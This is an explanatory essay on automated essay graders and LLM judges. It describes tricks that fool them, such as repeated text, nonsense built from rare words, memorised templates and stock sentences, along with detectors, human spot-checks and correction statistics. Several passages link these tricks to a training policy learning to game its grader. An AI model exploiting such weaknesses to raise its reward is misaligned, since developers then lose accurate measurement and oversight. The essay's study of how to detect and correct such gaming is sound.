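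The specialists found it easier to raise a score than to lower it. E-rater overrated 26 of the 30 essays they expected it to overrate, and underrated 10 of the 24 they expected it to underrate. The two most effective tricks were repeating the same paragraphs several times, and repeating one paragraph with its first sentence slightly changed and its other sentences reordered. E-rater gave some essays the top score of 6 for using key phrases from the question, although they only agreed with a statement they were supposed to analyse. The underrated essays included some with subtle transitions between ideas or many literary allusions.

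The specialists wrote every essay to produce a disagreement, so the 65% is not an error rate for ordinary exams. The 92% matters more because it means the tricks didn't confuse people much. Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might fail as the only grader in an important test.

ETS then added flags that send essays with this kind of repetition straight to human readers, and filters for essays that share few words with the question. These fixes catch particular tricks before e-rater's score counts, but they don't make the score depend on whether an argument makes sense.

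### Nonsense with the right features

Perelman set out to show that an essay could make little sense and still score well with automated graders. In 2014, he and three undergraduates from MIT and Harvard built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, in four weeks. It takes one to three keywords and produces an essay of about 500 words. One essay that received a 6 from e-rater contains the sentence "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." All four scoring programs they could access gave BABEL's essays high scores.

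BABEL's designers based it largely on the features that Attali and Burstein had published for e-rater. Long and rare words raised the scores on the two vocabulary features. BABEL built its sentences from grammatical templates, so they used a range of constructions and had no spelling mistakes, which kept the error rates low. It did make mistakes with articles and prepositions, but Perelman cites studies in which the classroom version of e-rater found only about 40% of article errors and 25% of preposition errors. Stock transition phrases and full paragraphs raised the scores for organization and development.

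For the practice version of the GRE, which accepted up to 1,000 words, Perelman generated two essays from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together. He submitted 19 pairs of essays, each with one essay for each of the two GRE tasks. The pairs' scores ranged from two 4s to two 6s on a scale of 1 to 6. Of the 38 essays, 16 received a 6, and 14 of those had between 950 and 999 words.

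ETS repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), Cahill, Chodorow and Flor generated 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 real questions from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5, and none of its existing warning flags went off. The 2016 version added features for coherence, grammaticality and the use of sources. It lowered many scores to 3 on three tasks, but made little difference on the fourth and none on the fifth, where students compare two texts. Perelman reads the published charts as showing almost all 5s on that fifth task.

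Cahill and colleagues suggest an explanation. They compared each feature's values in BABEL essays and real ones using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For word rarity, it was 1.00 on all five tasks. Such extreme vocabulary would make a person suspicious, but a weighted sum keeps raising the score as the words get rarer. In an invented example, a feature with 5% of the weight that is ten standard deviations above average adds as much to the score as a feature with 50% of the weight that is one standard deviation above.

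The same extremes make BABEL essays easy to detect. Cahill and colleagues trained a classifier on e-rater's own features, and it separated 21,851 BABEL essays from 19,409 real ones without error. They then ran it on 434,656 essays from actual exams. They report 76 flagged essays in the abstract, but their breakdown by task adds up to 90. Human readers had scored all but one of those 90 at 1 or marked them as unscorable, so false flags would harm hardly any competent students.

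The classifier's perfect accuracy is less impressive because vocabulary alone almost separated the two groups. It detects far too many rare words rather than a lack of meaning. Cahill and colleagues also tried to measure more directly whether an essay makes sense. They represented each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists, and calculated the average similarity between all pairs of content words in an essay. BABEL essays averaged 0.092 to 0.096, depending on the task, and real essays averaged 0.103 to 0.135. The two groups barely overlapped on four tasks but overlapped considerably on the task of comparing two texts.

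Perelman replies that the detector solves "a problem that does not exist". No student can run BABEL in an exam, and he never meant it as a tool for cheating. But students can memorise long words and pad their sentences, and he expects the detector to miss that. Cahill and colleagues agree that students are unlikely to produce BABEL's kind of text, and they note that an essay with only some nonsense in it would be harder to detect. The detector doesn't rebut Perelman's argument, because BABEL shows that e-rater can give a meaningless essay a high score, even if a second program later removes the essay.

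BABEL doesn't show how much a student could gain, though, and a milder version of one of its tricks had a smaller effect. Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014), in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer and rarer synonyms. According to a summary by Cahill and colleagues, 80% to 90% of the essays kept the same score. Perelman objects that 5% is a tiny change, only 10 words in a 200-word essay.

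He has a point, and the gain may not be small for the effort. If each of the remaining 10–20% of essays gained one point, the average gain was 0.1 to 0.2 points for changing one word in twenty. A student who changed one in five might gain several times as much, or might produce sentences odd enough to trigger other penalties. Bejar and colleagues tested a smaller share of changed words than that, and Perelman tested a far larger one.

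### Newer graders

Essay scorers built on neural networks can learn to rely on surface features, even though they don't use a list of features that a student could look up. This is because they learn from the same kind of human scores as scorers that do use such a list.

Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, tested this at ETS. They fitted DeBERTa, a fairly small language model from 2020, to the human scores of 15,528 school essays. On 10,356 other essays, its scores agreed with those of human raters at a QWK of 0.87. They then altered those essays in ways a student could manage in an exam, such as repeating the whole text or adding ten words typical of high-scoring essays. They also added a memorised paragraph that sounds impressive but means nothing, which begins "Conceptual dynamics often emerge through the oscillations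 of undefined frameworks."

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, ran similar tests on a grader built with much newer models, from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The models judge whether an answer contains particular features, such as a suggestion for resolving a conflict, and a regression combines the judgements into a score. The answers come from a test of personal and professional skills, in which students explain what they would do in a given situation. They average 54 words, and spelling and style are not supposed to affect the score.

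| Change to the text | DeBERTa, essays scored 1–6 | GPT-5 system, short answers scored 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text repeated once | +0.93 | −0.29 |
| Whole text repeated twice | +1.28 | – |
| Ten words typical of high-scoring essays | −0.09 | – |
| Empty but impressive paragraph | −0.05 | – |
| Restatement of the situation | – | +0.01 |
| Memorised sentence about being respectful | – | +0.17 |
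| Lines in random order | −0.06 | – |
| Words in random order | −2.10 | – |
| Answer to another question about the same skill | – | −0.73 |
| Answer to a question about a different skill | – | −1.42 |

Out-of-place vocabulary no longer raised scores. DeBERTa lowered them slightly, probably because it processes each word together with the words around it. Nonsense like BABEL's would presumably score badly too, since scrambling an essay's words lowered its score by more than two points.

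But DeBERTa was vulnerable to repetition, the trick that had worked best on e-rater in 2001. When Ravindran and Choi doubled the essays, nearly 80% gained at least one point. When they tripled them, half gained one point and another 40% gained two. Essays in the middle of the scale gained the most, so repetition could turn an inadequate essay into an adequate one. A few lines of code could catch this, as ETS's flags had done for years. It is more worrying that a grader in excellent agreement with human raters had learned the same fault from their scores. Students writing in good faith don't paste their essays in twice, so nothing in the data penalised repetition.

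The order of an argument also did not seem to affect DeBERTa's scores, though this test was weaker. Ravindran and Choi shuffled blocks of text separated by line breaks, which changes little in an essay with only a few paragraphs.

The GPT-5 system lowered the score for repetition and ignored padding, even when a restatement of the situation made the answer 77% longer. Misspelling hardly changed the scores until Walsh and Ivan had corrupted more than 30% of the characters, at which point a person can barely read the text. When they had a language model rewrite the answers in plainer or more elaborate English, the average score ranged from 2.89 for the plainest version to 3.22 for the most elaborate, which is a small effect.

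The memorised sentence "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational ..." still raised the average score from 3.11 to 3.28 and narrowed the spread of scores, which suggests that weak answers gained the most. Walsh and Ivan point out that the sentence has some relevant content, so a small gain isn't clearly a mistake. But it is also the kind of sentence a coaching company would tell students to memorise, and they tested only one, not several in combination.

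Off-topic answers lost points, but not always many. Answers that addressed the same skill as the question but were written for a different situation still averaged 2.38, and only 13% of them got the lowest possible score.

Walsh and Ivan's study is not enough to establish that newer models have solved the problem of repetition. Their system used different models from DeBERTa, but its developers also told it which behaviours to look for, while DeBERTa learned only from scores. The answers were far shorter than essays. Walsh and Ivan studied only one system, and both work for the company that runs the test.

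*Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) found a similar result for a narrower task, in which a language model decides whether a free-form answer matches a reference answer. The study prompted two models to write answers that would game the grader on difficult tests covering multiple subjects. The gaming prompts produced lower scores than the ordinary prompt, with one exception involving a very small grader. A reference answer leaves less room for surface features to affect the score, since an answer has to contain something specific to match.

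### Templates and detectors

Each of these experiments tested only one batch of tricks, but students who take an important exam have a reason to keep looking for new ones, and coaching companies can look on their behalf.

Some GRE results suggest that e-rater rewards surface features instead of quality. On essays about a general issue, it scored test takers from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human readers did. Wendler and Bridgeman call the gap puzzling because it didn't appear in other Asian countries or in Taiwan. Perelman quotes ETS researchers who suggest that coaching schools in mainland China may have students memorise large chunks of text, which human readers mark down as slightly off topic and e-rater rewards for its grammar and organisation. That explanation remains a conjecture. Wendler and Bridgeman also report evidence that e-rater is too lenient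 on grammar and overvalues long essays.

In an earlier ETS study, *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) searched more than 200,000 GRE essays for "shell language", meaning ready-made phrases that fit almost any topic. They had some of the essays rescored and found no evidence that shell language had affected the original scores. But human readers had helped score the essays, so the result doesn't show how e-rater would have scored them alone.

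Pearson, which runs a rival English test, has since described the problem in much more detail in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025). The typical template it describes is a complete essay with gaps. One from the internet opens with "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing that", followed by a blank for the topic. The rest has a few grammatical slips but is full of transitions and advanced vocabulary. Test takers can make it fit almost any question by inserting a few words, which gets around the main obstacle to memorising an essay, the exam's large pool of questions.

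Pearson's detector compares each essay with a list of known templates, cut into pieces because students mix them. It allows for small differences in wording and also looks for text copied from the question. It counts the words that match neither the templates nor the question, in total and as a share of the essay. A classifier uses these and similar counts to decide whether the essay relies heavily on templates. Developers can add newly found templates to the list without retraining the classifier.

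The detector flagged 32 of 106 test essays, and human raters had marked all 32 as heavily templated, for a precision of 100%. The raters had marked 55 essays in total, so its recall was 58%. Pearson chose a strict threshold because the detector runs automatically alongside the grader and a false flag could harm an honest student. With only 32 essays flagged, though, a detector that was wrong about up to 9% of its flags could also have produced no false flags in this test. It missed some essays because their templates were not on its list.

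Human raters had trouble with templates too. In a separate exercise with 4,000 essays, two raters agreed on whether an essay was templated 77% of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of 0.45. Samant and colleagues report that raters often give a student the benefit of the doubt when they first see a template, and recognise it only after reading several nearly identical essays. This complicates the critics' case, because people can miss a good template on a single reading, even though they can see at once that a BABEL essay is nonsense.

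After Pearson deployed its first detector, the share of essays it flagged declined steadily. The developers doubted that students had stopped using templates, and when they inspected recent essays and social media, they found that students had switched to new ones. People on online forums said that the "algorithm had changed". Pearson updated its list of templates, and the detection rate rose and then declined again. The same happened with each later release. Samant and colleagues withhold the rates and dates, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the swings were or how long each detector remained useful.

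Students adapt to the grader, so the measured recall of 58% applies only to the templates in use when Pearson collected the essays. Walsh and Ivan's results also cover only the tricks they thought of before students had much reason to find others. A policy in training can discover what still works faster than students and coaching companies can, because it receives a score for every answer it writes.

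Samant and colleagues observe that online coaches increasingly warn that a template alone won't earn a high score. The coaches now advise students to address the question, fill the template's gaps with more than single words and make sure that what they add is correct English. A student who follows that advice still recites a template, but has to do some of the writing that the test is supposed to measure.

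## The case for keeping a share of human ratings

Pearson's developers had to read recent essays to learn that students had switched templates. People who hold the intermediate view expect graders to need this kind of human checking routinely. They think a grader can do most of the scoring, but people should keep rating a chosen share of the texts to correct the grader's scores and notice when it fails.

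A grader can change without anyone intending it. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) studies an LLM judge that accepts or rejects answers after seeing a few marked examples in its prompt. The mix of accepted and rejected examples could inflate the share of answers the judge accepted, but not reduce it. Balancing the examples removed the inflation but left the judge just as unreliable on individual answers, so the paper recommends checking it against human ratings on each new kind of material. A grader can also be good on average but poor in one area. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most developers either treat a judge's output as the truth or apply rough corrections that ignore this unevenness.

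### State examinations

In spring 2024, Texas students wrote 9.7 million answers for the state's reading and language tests, about two-thirds of them short answers and the rest essays. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, an engine built by Cambium Assessment scored every answer, and people also scored 28.2% of them without seeing the engine's score. When both scored an answer, the person's score counted.

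| Why a person scored the answer | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Engine flagged the answer as unusual | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Engine had low confidence in its score | 16.3% | 16.5% |
| All reasons | 27.8% | 29.2% |

The confidence value comes from a separate statistical model, which uses the pattern of the engine's outputs to predict whether its score will match a person's. People score the answers with the lowest tenth of confidence values. The share in the table is higher than a tenth because Texas used two versions of the engine, and each picked its own lowest tenth. Cambium had fitted the first version to answers from earlier years. A few days after the test closed, it refitted the engine to human scores from the random check and rescored everything, so that the scores would reflect how students wrote and how people marked that spring.

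The engine gives a zero, without human review, to essays of eight words or fewer, essays copied mostly from the question or reading passage, and answers that consist mainly of repeated text. The last rule blocks the repetition trick that worked so well on DeBERTa.

Cambium used limits from earlier work on automated scoring to decide how far the engine could differ from human raters. For short answers, the engine's exact agreement with a human rater could be at most 5.25 percentage points lower than the agreement between two human raters, and its QWK at most 0.10 lower. Essays needed a QWK of at least 0.70, and on every question the engine's average score had to be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average. All 24 questions passed on the random sample, but many failed on the low-confidence answers.

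| | Random sample | Low-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Short answers (average)** | | |
| Exact agreement, two people | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Exact agreement, engine and person | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| QWK, two people | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| QWK, engine and person | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| **Essays (lowest and highest of eight questions)** | | |
| QWK for ideas, engine and person | 0.86–0.92 | 0.51–0.76 |
| QWK for grammar and spelling, engine and person | 0.81–0.88 | 0.38–0.67 |

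The confidence model does find answers that the engine scores unreliably. People agree with each other less on those answers too, but the engine's agreement with people falls further. The human scores also showed which answers Texas could score without people. Answers flagged for containing too many unknown words received a zero from people at least 97% of the time, and the agency is considering no longer sending them to people. But essays flagged for unusual engine scores, such as very short essays scored above the minimum, received human scores across the whole scale.

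The engine's pass on all 24 questions is slightly weaker evidence of its accuracy because it was refitted on part of the random sample used to test it. Cambium took 29% of the sample's short answers and 17% of its essays for refitting, and held back only about a seventh of those for testing. On the held-back answers, the engine failed on one tenth-grade question, matching the human score 77.0% of the time, while two people matched each other 84.1% of the time. On the full random sample, the engine's agreement rate for that question rose to 79.5%, which was enough to pass.

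Sending low-confidence scores to people also can't catch errors the engine makes with high confidence. If the engine can't distinguish a memorised essay from a typical good one, a person will probably see it only if it falls into the random tenth.

New Jersey, also working with Cambium, chose a similar design for the tests it introduced in spring 2026. According to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* (2026), the company's proposal assumed that people would score 25% of the responses. This planning figure implied more human scoring than the year before, when the engine alone scored about 90% of essays. Around 2016, one person and one engine scored every piece of writing in New Jersey, and a second person scored it if the first two scores were far apart.

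### Errors that outsiders found

Massachusetts had people score 10% of its essays in 2025 to check the automated grader, but this check missed a fault. A technical problem caused wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays (*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, Boston.com, 2025). In July, a teacher at a Lowell elementary school noticed that some of her school's scores didn't fit the essays. A district official reread three of them and found that two were off by one or two points. The third had received a zero, but she thought it deserved six out of seven.

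If the 10% was a random sample, it should have included about 140 of the faulty essays. But 140 essays among 75,000 can lower the overall agreement rate by only 0.2 percentage points, which nobody would notice. To find this fault from the sample, someone would have had to read the essays with the largest disagreements.

In Texas, most complaints came from school districts. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that the Dallas district had people rescore 5,420 tests that year, and 35% received higher scores. The year before, scores rose on about 43% of more than 4,600 rescored tests.

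These figures don't estimate the engine's error rate. The district chose which tests to send and had to pay $50 for each one whose score didn't improve, so it had good reason to send those most likely to gain points. The state also doesn't lower scores on review, so the count leaves out tests that a human rater would have scored lower than the engine did. Statewide, scores changed on about 6,200 of the 21,600 tests that were rescored, out of more than 3 million reading tests. The changed scores make up about 0.2% of all reading tests, but that isn't an error rate either, because nobody rescored the rest.

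In the 2024 random sample, the engine and the human raters gave different scores for ideas on 41–51% of essays, depending on the grade, and their average scores were nearly equal. If the person's score was higher in about half of those cases, ordinary disagreement would have raised the ideas score on 20–25% of randomly chosen essays under a rule that allows only increases. Compared with that, increases on 35% of a hand-picked set are not alarming.

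The third-grade results are harder to dismiss. Scores rose on 85% of about 450 third-grade tests from Dallas, and nearly 40% of the cases gained at least four points on a ten-point scale. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and the human raters differed by more than one point on either part of the third-grade essay only about 7% of the time. Dallas may have picked out the worst cases, or the engine may have had trouble scoring responses to that year's question. A random sample of the same third-grade essays would distinguish between these explanations.

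A Texas court ruled against the districts that had sued over automated scoring. Its chief justice pointed out that rescoring shows whether an engine and a person agree, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". Appeals also won't reveal gaming, because nobody appeals a memorised essay that scored too high.

### Correcting an average with a few human ratings

A random sample can do more than raise an alarm. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions, using an idea from survey sampling. Let $f$ be the grader's score and $Y$ the human score. People score $n$ randomly chosen answers, and the grader scores those and $N$ others. The estimate of the average human score is

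$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big)$$

The first term is the grader's average score on the $N$ answers that no person has read, and the second is its average error on the answers that people have read.

Suppose a grader accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. People then check 200 more, with these invented results:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
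|---|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts** | 140 | 6 | 146 |
| **Person rejects** | 26 | 28 | 54 |
| **Total** | 166 | 34 | 200 |

The grader accepted 83% of the 200 and people accepted 73%, so the grader is too generous by 10 points. Subtracting 10 from 80 gives 70%. This differs from the people's own 73% because the 200 answers happened to be slightly better than the rest, which the grader's scores reveal. (It accepted 83% of them, but only 80% of the 10,000.)

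| Method | Estimated share of good answers | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, 10,000 answers | 80% | ±0.8 points |
| People alone, 200 answers | 73% | ±6.2 points |
| Grader with correction | 70% | ±5.4 points |
| Grader with weighted correction | 71% | ±5.1 points |

Using the grader alone gives the narrowest margin of error, but the estimate is wrong. The last row uses a refinement from *PPI++* (2023), which takes a weighted average of the human-only estimate and the corrected one. The weight on the corrected estimate depends on how closely the grader's scores follow the human ones, so it is near zero for a useless grader, which then does almost no harm.

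The method makes no assumptions about how the grader works, but it needs a random sample, so the Dallas tests would not have worked. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the grader's scores must be independent of the data used for the correction. A grader that has learned from the checked answers will make unusually small errors on them, so the correction will be too small. Texas would have this problem if it used its whole random sample to correct the refitted engine.

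Developers need human ratings to check whether correcting an automated judge for a known bias, such as a preference for length, improves it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a collection of machine-written summaries in which people also gave longer ones higher scores. Correcting the judge for length made it worse at finding the best summaries, which nobody would have known without human scores.

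### How many human ratings a judge can save

In the example, the weighted correction makes 200 human ratings as informative as about 290. Having the grader score millions more answers would barely help, since it would narrow the margin only from 5.10 to 5.08 points. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this ceiling is general. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones, then the judge can multiply the value of each human rating by at most

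$$\tau_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

They then consider a judge whose verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are. In that case $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 and the multiplier at most 2, so the judge can save at most half of the human ratings, however many answers it scores.

A best case shows why. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge is also right about 90 of the answers. The most useful such judge rejects all ten wrong answers, so its ten errors must be correct answers that it also rejects. Half of its 20 rejections are therefore wrong. The squared correlation is 0.44 and the multiplier is 1.8. A judge that accepted every answer would also be right 90 times out of 100, but it would be no help. As the model and the judge both become more accurate, the best-case multiplier approaches 2 but never exceeds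 it.

The proof assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that people rate a uniform random sample, and that the correction is unbiased and uses only the scores, without modelling which questions are hard. Dorner and colleagues get the same limit for judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts, though only for the weighted correction. If the judge makes half as many errors as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 4. So a judge can save many more human ratings when checking an answer is far easier than producing it, or when the model is weak.

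In their experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts reached a factor of two only when leading models judged a far weaker one, and the factor was often much smaller. When judges gave probabilities instead, one judge's factor slightly exceeded two on a model only 5% less accurate than itself.

Agreement rates hide this problem. According to Dorner and colleagues, a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. The agreement rate alone therefore guarantees the right order only for models more than 30 points apart. They also describe an extreme case with two-option questions. If several models are right wherever the judge is right, and on some other questions too, the judge ranks them in reverse order because each additional correct answer differs from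 the judge's answer.

The theorem is about measuring a model's average score, so it applies to checking whether a policy is really improving, but not to how many human labels a reward model needs. As the policy's ability approaches the judge's, using the judge saves fewer human ratings. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction measured on one model may not hold for another. This matters within a single training run, because a policy late in training is in effect a different model from the one developers started with.

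### Human labels in training data

Developers who train on preferences can divide the labelling between people and models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use human labels mainly to find where a reward model goes wrong. Language models label the pairs it trains on, and people label the pairs that test it. The people may use search engines and language models, but they must make the final decision themselves.

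After each round of training, the developers look for new pairs that resemble the ones the reward model got wrong or judged with low confidence. They collect eight similar pairs for each error. For each correct choice made with probability $p$, they collect $8(1-p)$, rounded up, which is four pairs at 60% and one at 95%. Language models then label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs, and the developers then extended the collection to 26 million without further human labelling.

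This search has an advantage over Texas's confidence routing because a human label can expose an error that the grader made confidently, which is then used to search for similar ones. One of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3% on seven tests. The best earlier open model in the comparison averaged 73.8% and was almost nine times as large. Those scores come from fixed test pairs, though, and Liu and colleagues warn that such scores can be a weak guide to training results.

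In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of a correction term to training itself. They start by observing that adding a few human labels to many AI labels does not remove the bias. Suppose people have no preference for length, but an AI labeller picks the longer answer 60% of the time. If 1,000 human labels are combined with 99,000 AI labels, the longer answer still wins 59.9% of the comparisons.

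Their method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It lowers a loss, a number that is high when the policy's probabilities contradict the labels. The developers first compute this loss on all the AI-labelled pairs. On the human-labelled pairs they compute it twice, once with the AI's label and once with the person's, and subtract the average difference from the total:

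$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L_{\text{AI labels}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big(\ell_i^{\text{AI}} - \ell_i^{\text{human}}\big)$$

In the example about length, the 1,000 human labels would measure the ten-point bias, and the correction would apply to all of the data.

The weights $w_i$ are needed when one model wrote the human-labelled pairs and another wrote the AI-labelled ones. A human-labelled pair gets more weight if the second model was more likely than the first to write it. If each of its two answers was eight times as likely under the second model, the pair gets a weight of 64, so a few such pairs can dominate the correction. If the second model produces a kind of answer that the first never did, the human-labelled pairs contain no examples of it. This is a good reason to keep collecting human labels on new answers instead of relying on an old set.

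Xia and colleagues report that the method beat simple mixtures on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, and nearly matched training on clean labels on all three. Some of those clean labels came from a model used in place of human raters. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar result for image generators, with the largest gains where the AI labels differed most from human preferences.

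### Cost and rare gaming

The obvious objection is that people are expensive. Texas estimated that scoring its new tests entirely by hand would take four to five times as many human scorers and cost an extra $15–20 million a year. In a training run as large as DeepSeek's, with 5.3 million answers, checking even 1% at a minute each would take one person 22 working weeks. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts judge models on business decisions, concludes that human evaluation is the best method for open-ended tasks, but that adding newer models later means repeating the whole study, often without the same experts. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* therefore looks for a bound on how many human ratings a check requires and a principled way to choose the cases.

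A random sample is also likely to miss rare faults. If one answer in a thousand games the grader, 200 checks have an 18% chance of including at least one, and it takes about 3,000 checks to reach 95%. The rater must then recognise the trick, which Pearson's raters often failed to do when they saw a template for the first time.

In training, however, a trick that raises the reward becomes more common. Suppose people read five randomly chosen answers out of the 512 in each step. Their chance of seeing the trick in a given step is 0.5% when one answer in a thousand contains it and 41% when one in ten does. They would probably discover the gaming within a few steps of that point, but the policy would already have learned it, and the developers might have to repair the grader and repeat part of the run.

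Human raters could find the trick earlier by reading the most suspicious answers first. Texas, for example, sends very short essays with surprisingly high scores to experts. But someone has to anticipate what will look suspicious, and a sample chosen this way doesn't measure how often the grader is wrong overall. Texas also pays people to rate a random tenth of the answers.

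## Whether human ratings are a sound yardstick

Supporters and critics of automated graders both measure them against human scores, and people who want to keep some human ratings use them to correct the graders. If human ratings are unreliable, the evidence for all three positions is weaker.

### The working standard

Testing companies commonly judge scoring programs by rules of thumb from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012). The quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between the program's scores and a human rater's should be at least 0.70, and less than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters. The program's average score should also differ from the human average by less than 0.15 standard deviations. Texas set the same limits for QWK and average scores. The reason for the 0.70 minimum is that a program whose scores correlate at 0.70 with human scores accounts for about half of the variance in them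 (0.70 squared is 0.49).

Williamson and colleagues treat agreement with human raters as one criterion among several. Their framework also covers whether the scores relate to independent measures, whether the program works across different tasks, and how it affects subgroups of test takers. A small average difference between human and machine scores can hide a large one in a single group, as with e-rater's scores for GRE essays from mainland China.

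### Allowing for rater error

A program's QWK with a human rater depends on how reliable the rater is, as well as on the program. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, a report from ETS, examine a measure that separates the two. Let $M$ be the program's score for an answer and $T$ the average score that the answer would get from a very large number of raters. The proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE) is

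$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(M-T)^2\big]}{\text{var}(T)}$$

It is 1 if the program always gives the raters' consensus score, and 0 if the program does no better than giving every answer the overall average. Nobody can observe $T$, but the error can still be estimated. If $H$ is one person's rating and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of individual ratings around the consensus, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(M-T)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(M-H)^2\big] - \sigma^2$$

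To estimate $\sigma^2$, at least some of the answers need two human ratings.

The table below shows what a QWK of 0.70 would mean with more and less reliable raters, assuming the program's scores have the same mean and spread as a single rater's.

| Correlation between two human raters | QWK, program and one rater | PRMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
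| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

A QWK of 0.70 is a poor result when the raters are very consistent, and a program with that result would fail the limit on the drop from human agreement. But 0.70 is close to the best possible with the least consistent raters in the table. A program that always gave the exact consensus score would have a QWK of only 0.67 with one of those raters, so it would fail the standard.

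Casabianca and colleagues also mention an item with a QWK of 0.86 but a PRMSE of only 0.25. Rater error alone can't explain this gap, because a QWK of 0.86 would imply a PRMSE of at least 0.72 if the program's and the rater's scores had the same mean and spread. The two figures may come from different samples, since few answers usually get a second rating. In their main dataset, only 568 of 11,532 test takers had two human scores.

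Researchers tested how low PRMSE can safely go by adding noise to a program's scores on one item from an English test for schoolchildren and recalculating the students' results. On the shortest version of the test, where the item was worth 8.7% of the points, the original program scores put 98.8% of students in the same performance level as human scores did. When the added noise lowered PRMSE to 0.46, the share fell to 90.0%. Based only on this item, the researchers suggest a minimum PRMSE of 0.70 unless there is other evidence for the scores, such as a correlation with an external measure of the skill. Between 0.70 and about 0.95, they would still consider the length of the test and the consequences for students.

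PRMSE corrects for errors that cancel out when many people rate the same answer, but not for errors the raters share, such as overvaluing long essays. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could also shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. They propose ways to test this but have no data yet.

### Language models as essay scorers

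Unlike e-rater, a language model can score an essay without any human scores for that task. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls for more evidence than older programs needed, including evidence that the model's scores stay consistent over time.

Agreement between language models and human raters varies widely. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, collected 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. The 38 studies for which they recorded QWK had values from 0.00 to 0.97, many of them below 0.70. In one study, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, the prompt and the set of essays.

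Some of this spread probably comes from the tasks, which ranged from primary school writing to physics essays, and some from the models. Agreement tended to be higher with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, with detailed rubrics and example essays, and on standard public datasets. Some studies also reported only their best result, while others reported the full range. Li and colleagues couldn't test any of these explanations. They had planned to record whether each study used prompt engineering or fine-tuning, but gave up because the studies were often unclear about it.

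The range is weak evidence about current models, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were the most common models in the collection. A low figure could also reflect either a poor grader or poor human ratings. Double-scored essays would help to distinguish the two.

### How firmly people hold their preferences

Often only one person has judged each pair of answers in a reward model's training data. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how well people keep track of such choices. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained 10 of their choices. For six of those 10, the screen showed the answer they had chosen, and for the other four it showed the answer they had rejected.

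Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that explained Lucifer's title of "morning star" by the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

The other 91% weren't all deceived. Some participants didn't object to the swaps at the time but described them in a questionnaire afterwards, and some explanations matched the original choice instead of the answer on the screen. A person can also choose well and then forget the wording. The experiment casts more doubt on people's explanations for their choices than on the choices themselves.

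Another of Wu's results casts more doubt on the raters' choices themselves. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. If each pair has a better answer and two raters independently pick it equally often, 56.1% agreement implies that each is right about 67% of the time.

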